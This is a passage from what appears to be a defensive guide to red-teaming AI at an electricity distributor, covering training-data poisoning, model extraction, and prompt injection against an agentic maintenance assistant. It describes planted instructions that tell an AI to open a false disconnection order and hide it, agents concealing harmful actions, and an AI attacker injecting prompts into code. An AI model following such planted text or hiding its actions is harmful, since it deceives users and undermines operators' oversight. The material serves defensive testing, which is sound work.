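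Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the team also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and trained every combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

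The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and successful attacks produced rises above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to supply 0.1% of the data, roughly 600 times as much.

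The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a listed domain and change its content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, for about $60.

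But gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than those models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic versions of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

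A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command.

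When the trigger was ordinary-looking text that the victim's own computer might supply, the attack success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. The tests allowed 32 attempts, so these rates are higher than the chance of success on a single try, but an agent in daily use could encounter the trigger many times.

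Hu and colleagues did not replicate the 2025 study. Their three models were all trained on the same amount of text and the same amount of poison, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The lowest poison rate they tried, 0.0005%, does allow a rough comparison. It amounted to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 2025 study's 250 documents, and the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model.

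The results on clean inputs are the most troubling for testers. After initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Without the trigger, poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. The distributor could run weeks of acceptance tests on ordinary work and find nothing wrong with such an agent.

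*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models whose training data included planted public comments favouring one answer over another. About 40% of the effect survived instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, in a model of 65 million parameters, but less than 15% survived in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion. Larger models therefore kept less of this influence, whereas Hu and colleagues found that backdoors worked better in larger models. One possible reason for the difference is that instruction tuning changes everyday answers but seldom includes a backdoor's trigger.

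Poisoned data can also make a model worse at predicting clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the relative rise in perplexity, which measures this damage, was roughly Cpᵃ, where p is the poisoned share of the data and C and a vary with the model and the length of training. This is compatible with the 2025 result, because the share of bad data can determine how far a model deteriorates overall, while the number of poisoned documents determines whether it learns one narrow behaviour.

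These experiments make it unwise to treat a model's good behaviour in ordinary use as evidence that it has no backdoor. None of them shows that someone has planted a backdoor in a commercial assistant, or that 250 documents would be enough to make one open false work orders. The distributor can ask the developer how it filters training data and looks for backdoors, and can test whether the controls outside the model would stop a false order, whatever its cause.

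### Extraction and privacy attacks

Extraction means querying a model to recover its private data or copy its abilities. Anyone who could submit readings to the toy transformer model and see its exact scores could copy it by working out its three weights from three well-chosen queries. For large neural networks, Vassilev and colleagues report that exact copying is impossible, but an attacker may be able to build a model that performs about as well.

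A copied model can cost the supplier sales, but the greater risk to the distributor is that an attacker can use the copy's weights to calculate the evasion attack described above without sending suspicious readings to the real system. To check whether the model can be copied, a tester can give a colleague an ordinary user's account and a fixed number of queries, then measure how often the copy agrees with the original. The tester might find that 5,000 queries produced a copy that agreed on 94% of transformers, and that nobody noticed the traffic. Limiting queries and hiding exact scores would slow an attacker down, though a determined one could get round both.

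Other attacks extract information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether the training data included a particular record. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was included. For a hospital, revealing this can be a breach in itself, because a person's membership of a study may reveal that they have a rare disease. Property inference recovers facts about the dataset as a whole, such as what proportion of one manufacturer's transformers failed. Reconstruction recovers the contents of individual records.

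Membership inference is a minor worry for the distributor's present systems, since it hardly matters if an outsider learns that a certain transformer was in the training data. It would matter much more if the company trained a model on household electricity use. If the assistant's supplier fine-tuned the language model on documents from several customers, one customer might also be able to get it to repeat another customer's documents.

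Testers can check for such leaks with canaries, which are invented records that are easy to recognise. They add these to the training data and later try to get the trained model to reproduce them. The supplier has to cooperate because the canaries must go in before training. A finding might read: "The model reproduced 7 of 50 planted contract clauses in full for a user with no special access."

Differential privacy is the strongest general defence against membership inference and reconstruction. It sets a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record from the trained model, but usually makes the model less accurate. Organisations often choose a loose limit to keep their results useful, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring the leakage as well as relying on the theoretical limit. Differential privacy protects only the training data, so it does not prevent attackers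 from copying the model.

### Tampered models and components

The distributor trained neither of its models from scratch, so it depends on its suppliers' security. An attacker could publish a backdoored model for others to build on, break into a supplier and alter a model before delivery, or tamper with the software used in training. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates the random choices made during training, which makes the model less accurate on selected classes. They also cite research in which backdoors persisted after a buyer fine-tuned the model or gave it further safety training.

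A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads it. Kiribuchi and colleagues list this as code injection, which has no entry in NIST's 2025 index. A conventional security scanner may catch this code, but it won't detect a backdoor the model has learned, because that behaviour is spread across the model's numerical weights.

The simplest test checks the delivery process. A supplier can publish a cryptographic hash of each model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the distributor can check that the file it receives has the same hash. A tester makes a harmless change to a model file and tries to install it on a test server. If the server installs the file despite the mismatched hash and nobody receives an alert, the tester has a clear finding with an inexpensive remedy.

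A matching hash proves only that the distributor has the file its supplier released, so the hash will still match if someone poisoned the model before release. The distributor should also ask where the model and its training data came from, and design the surrounding system on the assumption that the model may be compromised. NIST's 2025 edition describes building models that can withstand this kind of tampering as a "critical open problem".

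### What chatbot guidance leaves out

Much of the guidance an operator is likely to find first concerns language models. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), an international organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a top-ten list of security risks for applications built on them, including prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and supply-chain weaknesses. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise the list's clarity but warn that its focus on language models may limit its use for other kinds of AI. They also acknowledge that their own institute's red-teaming guide covers the process of testing language models and mentions only a few attacks as illustrations.

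Guidance of this kind tends to omit evasion of models that read sensors or tables, poisoning through routine retraining, and attempts to infer what was in a predictive model's training data. These omissions matter to operators of essential services because most industrial uses of AI were still predictive when NIST published its 2025 edition. At the distributor, a team that worked only from the OWASP list would test the assistant but could easily leave out the transformer model, because it doesn't accept prompts.

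## Attacks through instructions to language models and agents

The distributor's assistant takes prompts from engineers and also reads documents that outsiders write. Attackers can exploit both, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

### Why instructions and data get mixed up

When an engineer asks which oil a transformer takes, the software around the model builds one long input from the supplier's standing instructions, the engineer's question, passages from the manuals and the results of any tools the assistant has already used.

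Developers mark where each part of the input begins. They also train models to give the standing instructions more weight than a retrieved document, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. But an attacker can imitate the markers, because they are part of the same input, and the ranking is only a tendency that the model learned from examples, with no separate program to enforce it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took successful attacks from a public competition and tried them on a range of models. Attacks that imitated the format of genuine instructions, or of earlier messages in the conversation, worked about 30% of the time.

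The developer can't simply train the assistant to disregard every instruction in a document, because engineers need it to pass on instructions from maintenance manuals, such as draining the oil before opening the tank. Sometimes they also want it to act on them. If a genuine safety notice recommends replacing a part, an engineer may ask the assistant for a work order.

### Who attacks whom

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but the attackers and victims differ:

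| Attack | Attacker | Main victim | Example at the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user of the system | The operator | An employee words a request so that the assistant opens an order he has no authority to open |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who may never use the system | The operator and the user | A supplier's safety notice makes the assistant open a false order |
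| Jailbreak | A user of the model | Often people outside the company | An employee gets the assistant to explain how to make a weapon |

Direct injection overrides the instructions of whoever built or runs the application, while a jailbreak gets past refusals that the developer trained into the model. One message can do both. In a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) use "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party.

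Other researchers use "prompt injection" more loosely. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 commercial models, but the content categories included hate speech and specialised advice, so many of the attacks were closer to jailbreaks. Cisco found that the success rate of single-message attacks poorly predicted the rate over a longer conversation. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, while three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversation than in single messages. This matters more when the attacker is a dishonest user, who can keep sending messages, than when it is a supplier whose document the model reads once.

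Indirect attacks can also be more effective than direct ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a competition they ran in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents using 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. When a supplier quotes a rate for "prompt injection", the distributor should ask whether the testers tried direct attacks, indirect attacks or both.

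### One false work order

Suppose an attacker takes over the account of a small firm that sells transformer gaskets and uploads a revised safety notice. Nearly all of the notice is genuine, but one passage tells any AI system that processes it to open an order to disconnect a particular transformer and not to mention the order in its answer. An engineer later asks the assistant an ordinary question about gaskets.

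| What happens | What to test |
|---|---|
| The notice enters the document library | Who can add or replace documents? Does the text that the software extracts match what a person sees on the page? |
| The system retrieves the notice to answer the engineer | Which questions bring it up? Does the system record where each passage came from? |
| The model processes the planted passage | How often does the model follow it, over repeated attempts and different wordings? |
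| The assistant calls the work-order tool | Does the maintenance system accept an order that no engineer requested? Can the assistant choose a category of order that needs no approval? |
| The assistant answers the gasket question and leaves out the order | Does the engineer receive a separate notice of every order opened in her name? |
| A second engineer approves the order | Does the approval screen show the original request and the source document? How many engineers reject a false order? |
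| A crew disconnects the transformer | Does the control room check the reason first? Can an investigator trace the order back to the notice? |

The testers should continue even if the model doesn't follow the planted passage. They can enter a false order by hand, as though the model had followed it, and see whether the maintenance system, the second engineer and the control room catch the error.

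The assistant's own answer gives the engineer little protection, because an attack can make the assistant hide what it did. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, most scenarios required participants to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In roughly half of those, its final answer also met the organisers' criteria, which included concealment. Users could read the full log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

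Human approval is a better safeguard if the assistant can't decide which actions need it. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies tell designers and operators to decide this in advance. If routine orders skip approval and the assistant can label a disconnection as routine maintenance, the assistant can effectively decide that the disconnection doesn't need approval.

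The distributor can run the whole test without affecting the grid. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, uses mock tools that record the agent's attempted actions without changing real equipment. It gives each model 130 scenarios, of which 80 contain attacks and 10 contain properly approved changes. The distributor's test needs both kinds, because an assistant that never opened a work order would pass every attack test.

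A defence can fail in the same way. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, including the parts the user needs. Under one attack it blocked most injections, but the agent finished the user's task only 16% of the time. The testers at the distributor should therefore also record whether the engineer got a correct answer about the gasket.

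### What tools, credentials, memory and other agents add

A successful injection makes a chatbot write something misleading, but an agent can act on the injection, and the damage then depends largely on what the agent can access. The six agencies sort the resulting risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

OWASP, whose list for language-model applications came up earlier, has a separate top ten for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced it in December 2025 and linked most of the entries to real incidents. The entries run from ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative and has nothing to do with superintelligence. The two lists divide the subject differently, but they pair up roughly as follows:

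| Agencies' category | Closest OWASP entries | A question for the distributor's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Can the assistant open orders that the engineer using it could not? |
| Design and configuration | Supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05) | If an administrator withdraws a permission, does the assistant lose it at once? |
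| Behaviour | Goal hijack (ASI01), rogue agents (ASI10) | Can a document change the task that the assistant is carrying out? |
| Structure | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure communication between agents (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08) | Does one false entry spread to other tools and agents? |
| Accountability | Exploitation of people's trust in agents (ASI09) | Can an investigator tell who or what caused an order? |

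The two risks in the last pair match least closely, so the distributor needs to test for both. The agencies are mainly concerned that nobody will be able to reconstruct why an agent acted, while OWASP's entry covers polished explanations that persuade people to approve something harmful.

Tools can make an attack very easy. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and, in the same message, to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Because the request needs no clever wording, a team that tested only elaborate injections could miss this attack.

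An agent's credentials let an attacker who manipulates it act with its authority. In one scenario, a procurement agent has access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program misuses its access on behalf of someone who has less. The audit log looks normal because it shows a trusted agent performing its usual tasks.

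The gasket supplier similarly has no account in the maintenance system but can influence an assistant that has one. The testers should check that each log entry names the engineer and the source documents as well as the assistant.

Text planted in an agent's memory can change its behaviour long after the original exchange. OWASP cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example. If the distributor's assistant keeps notes between conversations, a notice it read in March could cause a false order in November, after someone has deleted the notice. To test this, the team can plant a harmless marked instruction, end the session, and look for its effects a week later, including in another engineer's conversations.

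Each additional agent is another system that an attacker can deceive. If the distributor later buys an agent that schedules crews, that agent will receive the false order from the company's own maintenance system and have little reason to suspect it. The agencies therefore suggest red-team exercises that involve several agents, along with deliberate component failures.

The attacker may also be an AI agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with the company's real-time safety filters switched off. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent using the model mistook real software developers for part of the exercise and submitted malicious code to one of their projects. It added a prompt injection meant to hijack any AI coding assistant that reviewed the code. The developer rejected the submission,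 and AISI found no resulting harm.

Defenders have used the same weakness against attackers. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes how the security company Tracebit planted decoy credentials containing text designed to trigger an attacking agent's safety refusals. Across five models, agents completed at least one attack route in 91% of ordinary runs but only 15% of runs with the decoys. Tracebit had not tested models with the refusals removed, which a serious attacker might well use.

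The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Answering questions from manuals can qualify, but disconnecting a transformer hardly does. The agencies also accept human approval as a control for high-impact actions, so the distributor's present design doesn't clearly contradict their advice. It would still be safer to remove the assistant's ability to open disconnection orders and have engineers open them. Testers would then confirm that the assistant can't open them, which is much easier than showing that no document can mislead it.

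### The government's first hijacking experiment

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, published an experiment on what it called agent hijacking, in which an indirect injection diverts an agent to a harmful task. The experiment, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo, a test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters data containing instructions for a malicious one. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious task.

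The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the more resistant models. The US team and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know a particular company's system in detail.

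The team then tried five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25, but the rate varied widely between tasks. CAISI points out that mass data theft deserves attention even if it seldom works, while running a malicious script was both damaging and often successful. The distributor should likewise report false disconnection orders separately from less serious errors, such as a wrong priority on a routine inspection.

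The model is long out of date, so these percentages can't be used to judge a product on sale now. The comparison between the old and new attacks is still useful because it shows that a test using only the published attacks would have missed most of the danger.

### Competitions and automated attackers since then

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on the newest large public competition with detailed results. The AI security company Gray Swan ran it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or payment systems (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

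The 0.5% rate measures single attempts, many of them practice. Participants still found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. But they had advantages that few real attackers would have, because they could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Each attack had to succeed in a single turn, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over several exchanges.

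One type of attack, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. If the distributor can't afford to develop its own attacks, it would benefit from asking a testing firm for ones that have worked against stronger models than the one in its assistant.

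Testing guidance shouldn't assume that a more capable model is safer. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US centre CAISI, reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

Leading models have since become much harder to hijack with known attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the company's results for many models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that up to 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Downloadable models generally did worse, which matters especially to operators who use them because their data must stay on site.

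Gemini 4 Argon looks less secure against an attacker that adapts. Kurakin and colleagues had 16 AI agents in eight teams share notes and look for injections that would make a model take an action unrelated to its task. They allowed up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Three downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted the attack in only one scenario. The weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a good result partly reflects the strength of the attacker available to the testers.

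Two features of this experiment made hijacking easier. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, and they chose actions that were not necessarily harmful, so a model's training to avoid causing harm was less likely to block them. The second feature makes the result more relevant to the distributor, because its assistant normally produces work orders and the model may not classify one as harmful.

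The attacking agents also received the target's response to each attempt. A supplier who uploads a notice would normally get no such feedback, but an attacker can practise elsewhere first. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes OpenAI doing this with GPT-Red, a model it trains to find injections. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut one item's price to 50 cents, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. Someone who bought the same maintenance assistant as the distributor could rehearse in a similar way.

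Defences outside the model can change the results considerably. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards and never succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. The distributor therefore needs results for the complete product it is buying, with the same settings. Developers' own figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none with its Gemini 3 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution even about results from one automated attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, because Shade was trained against Claude models.

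A test with many attacks isn't necessarily thorough either. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained a separate copy of it on each tool's successful attacks. Help Net Security reports that one tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. Up to 19 of 40 unfamiliar attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 of 40 against the other copy. The test was small, but the pattern recurred in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. A supplier that advertises thousands of attacks should be able to say how many different techniques those attacks use.

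### Which attacks an operator should test

Much published red teaming concerns people who misuse a model to harm others. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that get a model to comply with more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical or biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI put the cost for those models above $14,200.

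This work is important, but the distributor would gain little by repeating it. It has no experts in chemical weapons and can't retrain the model, and an employee who wants that sort of help can use a public chatbot. The developer can fix the weakness for everyone, and the distributor can use the published results when it chooses a product.

Only the distributor can test its own work orders, permissions and approval habits as it uses them. Guidance for operators must therefore cover attacks on the operator's system, meaning any attack that turns the operator's data, money, equipment or authority against the operator. These clearly include indirect injection. They also include the insider's request that the update agent clear the firewall logs, which a rule that excluded attacks by users would miss.

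Some jailbreaks belong there too. Kurakin and colleagues note that a model's knowledge of security can keep it from doing harm even after an injection has misled it. A jailbreak that weakens the model's refusals could remove this protection, so the distributor's testers should combine jailbreaks with injections when the goal is a false work order. If the distributor ever opens the assistant to customers, it should add a modest set of tests for abusive or dangerous answers, because those answers would appear under the distributor's name.

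## How a red-team exercise is planned and carried out

Once the distributor knows which attacks matter, it has to organise the people, permissions and time to try them. Two published methods cover a whole exercise. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has 15 steps, from deciding to form a team to checking the repairs. The institute revised it after running an exercise on a system that, much like the distributor's assistant, answers questions from stored documents. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) has eight phases and follows an earlier red-teaming guide announced by OWASP (2025).

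| Part of the exercise | Japanese guide | OWASP manual |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Steps 1–5: decision, budget and contracts, plan, test environment, emergency contacts | Planning |
| Learning about the system | Within steps 3 and 6, from diagrams and settings | Reconnaissance, attack surface mapping |
| Attacking | Steps 6–10: risk scenarios, attack scenarios, attacks, records, clean-up | Exploitation, persistence, impact assessment |
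| Acting on the results | Steps 11–15: analysis, two reports, improvement plan, follow-up | Reporting, remediation |

The Japanese institute's guide is mainly for companies that develop or provide AI systems, and a third of its steps come before anyone plans an attack. Five of the eight phases in OWASP's manual cover what an attacker would do. One of these, persistence, has no step of its own in the Japanese guide. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, wrote when a draft came out in July that testers in this phase check whether an attack outlasts a single chat session, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory. An operator could reasonably use the Japanese guide to organise its exercise and OWASP's manual to plan its attacks.

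Both methods are for generative AI, so the transformer model needs a separate plan. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* has a shorter, eight-step sequence that also suits predictive models.

### Purpose and threat model

An exercise should help someone make a decision. The distributor's managers want to know whether the assistant can keep its permission to open work orders through the winter, when losing a transformer does the most harm.

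Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with the harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Their team at Microsoft describes each attack under five headings, which the distributor could fill in like this:

| Heading | The distributor's entry |
|---|---|
| Impact | A working transformer goes out of service on a very cold night |
| System | The assistant, its document library and the maintenance system |
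| Actor | Someone who has taken over a supplier's account |
| Methods | Upload a doctored safety notice, then phone an engineer to hurry the approval |
| Weakness | The assistant follows planted text, and the approval screen doesn't show where the order came from |

The last entry is a guess until the testers try it. The actor does not have to be hostile. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. For example, an engineer might cause a wrong order by uploading an outdated manual.

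Starting with the harm saves effort because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the examples of a creative writing assistant, where the risk is low, and a tool that summarises patient records, where it is higher. They also recommend considering what the model can do. Many large models can read base64, a code that turns data into plain letters and digits, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. A small model that can't read base64 won't follow those instructions, so testing it for this attack would probably waste time.

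The Japanese institute sets a broader scope and says the scenarios must address seven concerns, including toxic output, misinformation and fairness as well as security. A company needs that breadth for a public chatbot but less of it for an internal maintenance tool, and the institute lets organisations set a lower standard where a concern hardly applies.

### Who takes part

The institute wants a red team to include someone to plan and carry out the attacks, as well as experts on the AI system and its field of use. For the distributor, that could mean two hired testers and one of its own transformer engineers. The attackers must be independent of the manager responsible for the assistant, but she still takes part because she knows how the system works and will have to get it repaired. Someone who knows the maintenance system should join too, since the assistant's mistakes end up there.

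Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams, which have the resources to make them. Testers therefore don't have to judge their own repairs, but a risk can go unfixed if the product team has no money left. The distributor should set aside money and time for repairs before the exercise starts.

Few operators employ anyone who can attack a language model. If the distributor hires a firm, the institute recommends a contract that protects confidential information, forbids subcontracting and allows audits. It also suggests agreeing in advance on liability for any damage the exercise causes.

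OWASP publishes criteria for choosing an AI red-teaming firm. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), the warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that examine only what the model writes.

### How much the testers should know

Testers, like attackers, can know different amounts about the system. In a black-box test they have only an outsider's view, in a grey-box test they have partial knowledge, such as a diagram of the system, and in a white-box test they have full access to its design and settings.

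The Japanese institute expects many exercises to mix these levels, because different companies supply different components. The distributor's assistant runs on a commercial language model, which the testers can attack only from outside. But the distributor can show them how its document library and maintenance system work, and who has permission to do what. The supplier might also agree to share the assistant's standing instructions.

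The institute considers black-box testing the closest to an attacker's position. It matches the attacker's knowledge, but a patient attacker may have months, while the testers have three weeks. If they spend two of those weeks finding out which tools the assistant can use, something a former contractor would already know, the exercise mostly measures how well the distributor hides its documentation.

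Some reconnaissance is still useful. NeuralTrust gives the example of identifying a system's model family from how it refuses unsafe requests. The distributor could allow two days for reconnaissance, to learn what a stranger can discover, and then give the testers the diagrams. This grey-box approach is probably the best use of a small budget.

### Scope and rules of engagement

The scope states what an exercise will cover. The rules of engagement are its written limits: the targets, permitted methods, times, contacts and who may stop it. For a small exercise, one paragraph can summarise both:

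For 15 working days, two outside testers and one of our transformer engineers will try to make the maintenance assistant open a false disconnection order, reveal confidential supplier prices or give dangerous advice. They will work on a replica with the live system's model version, settings, permissions and filters, but no connection to the grid. They will have one supplier account, one engineer account and, from the third day, the system diagrams. They may upload documents, message the assistant, and phone the six engineers who have agreed to approve orders on the replica. They may not attack the live system or other companies' servers, deceive anyone else, or overload any service. The company that supplies and hosts the language model has agreed in writing to receive the attack messages. The duty control manager or her deputy can stop the exercise at any time. The testers will report urgent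 flaws the same day and repeat every successful attack after the repairs.

A looser scope would make the exercise easier to pass. If the distributor had asked its supplier only to "red-team the assistant for prompt injection", the supplier could have met that request by disconnecting the work-order tool, sending 500 published attacks through the chat window and reporting that the assistant had refused nearly all of them.

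Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that this vagueness lets organisations run weak tests and still claim compliance. Red teams often lack the resources or permission to attempt realistic attacks, and nobody makes the organisation fix what the teams find, which creates a false sense of security. Gekker and colleagues want standards for rigorous red teaming that match the abilities of the expected attackers.

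The paper's support for this is mostly expert opinion. Fourteen people at a workshop rated possible priorities for AI security by importance, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Specifications for red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and could profit from stricter specifications. They disclose this, and RAND, which employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

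*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that published exercises differed in what they tested, which attackers they assumed, and how the results were used. It warned that offering red teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater", and proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

A specification can also be too detailed. If it lists every attack, developers will prepare for those attacks, and the exercise turns into a benchmark. The distributor's scope avoids this by specifying the harms, the access, the working time and the requirement to retest, while leaving the choice of attacks to the testers.

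### Three scenarios for the assistant

The Japanese institute separates a risk scenario, which describes what could go wrong and whom it would hurt, from an attack scenario, which describes a route an attacker could take. The distributor's three scenarios combine them:

| Scenario | Whom the testers play | Route | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| False disconnection | An outsider using a gasket supplier's account | Upload a safety notice with a planted instruction, then press an engineer to approve the order | An engineer on the replica approves an order to disconnect a healthy transformer |
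| Leaked prices | An employee with no role in purchasing | Ask the assistant indirect questions over several conversations | The assistant reveals any of 20 invented prices that the testers placed in restricted contracts |
| Dangerous advice | An outsider with the same supplier account | Upload a manual with a false limit for moisture in transformer oil | The assistant repeats the false limit to an engineer without a warning, even after someone deletes the manual |

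The third scenario involves no tool, so a team that watched only the maintenance system would miss it. Testing it also requires the transformer engineer to judge the answers.

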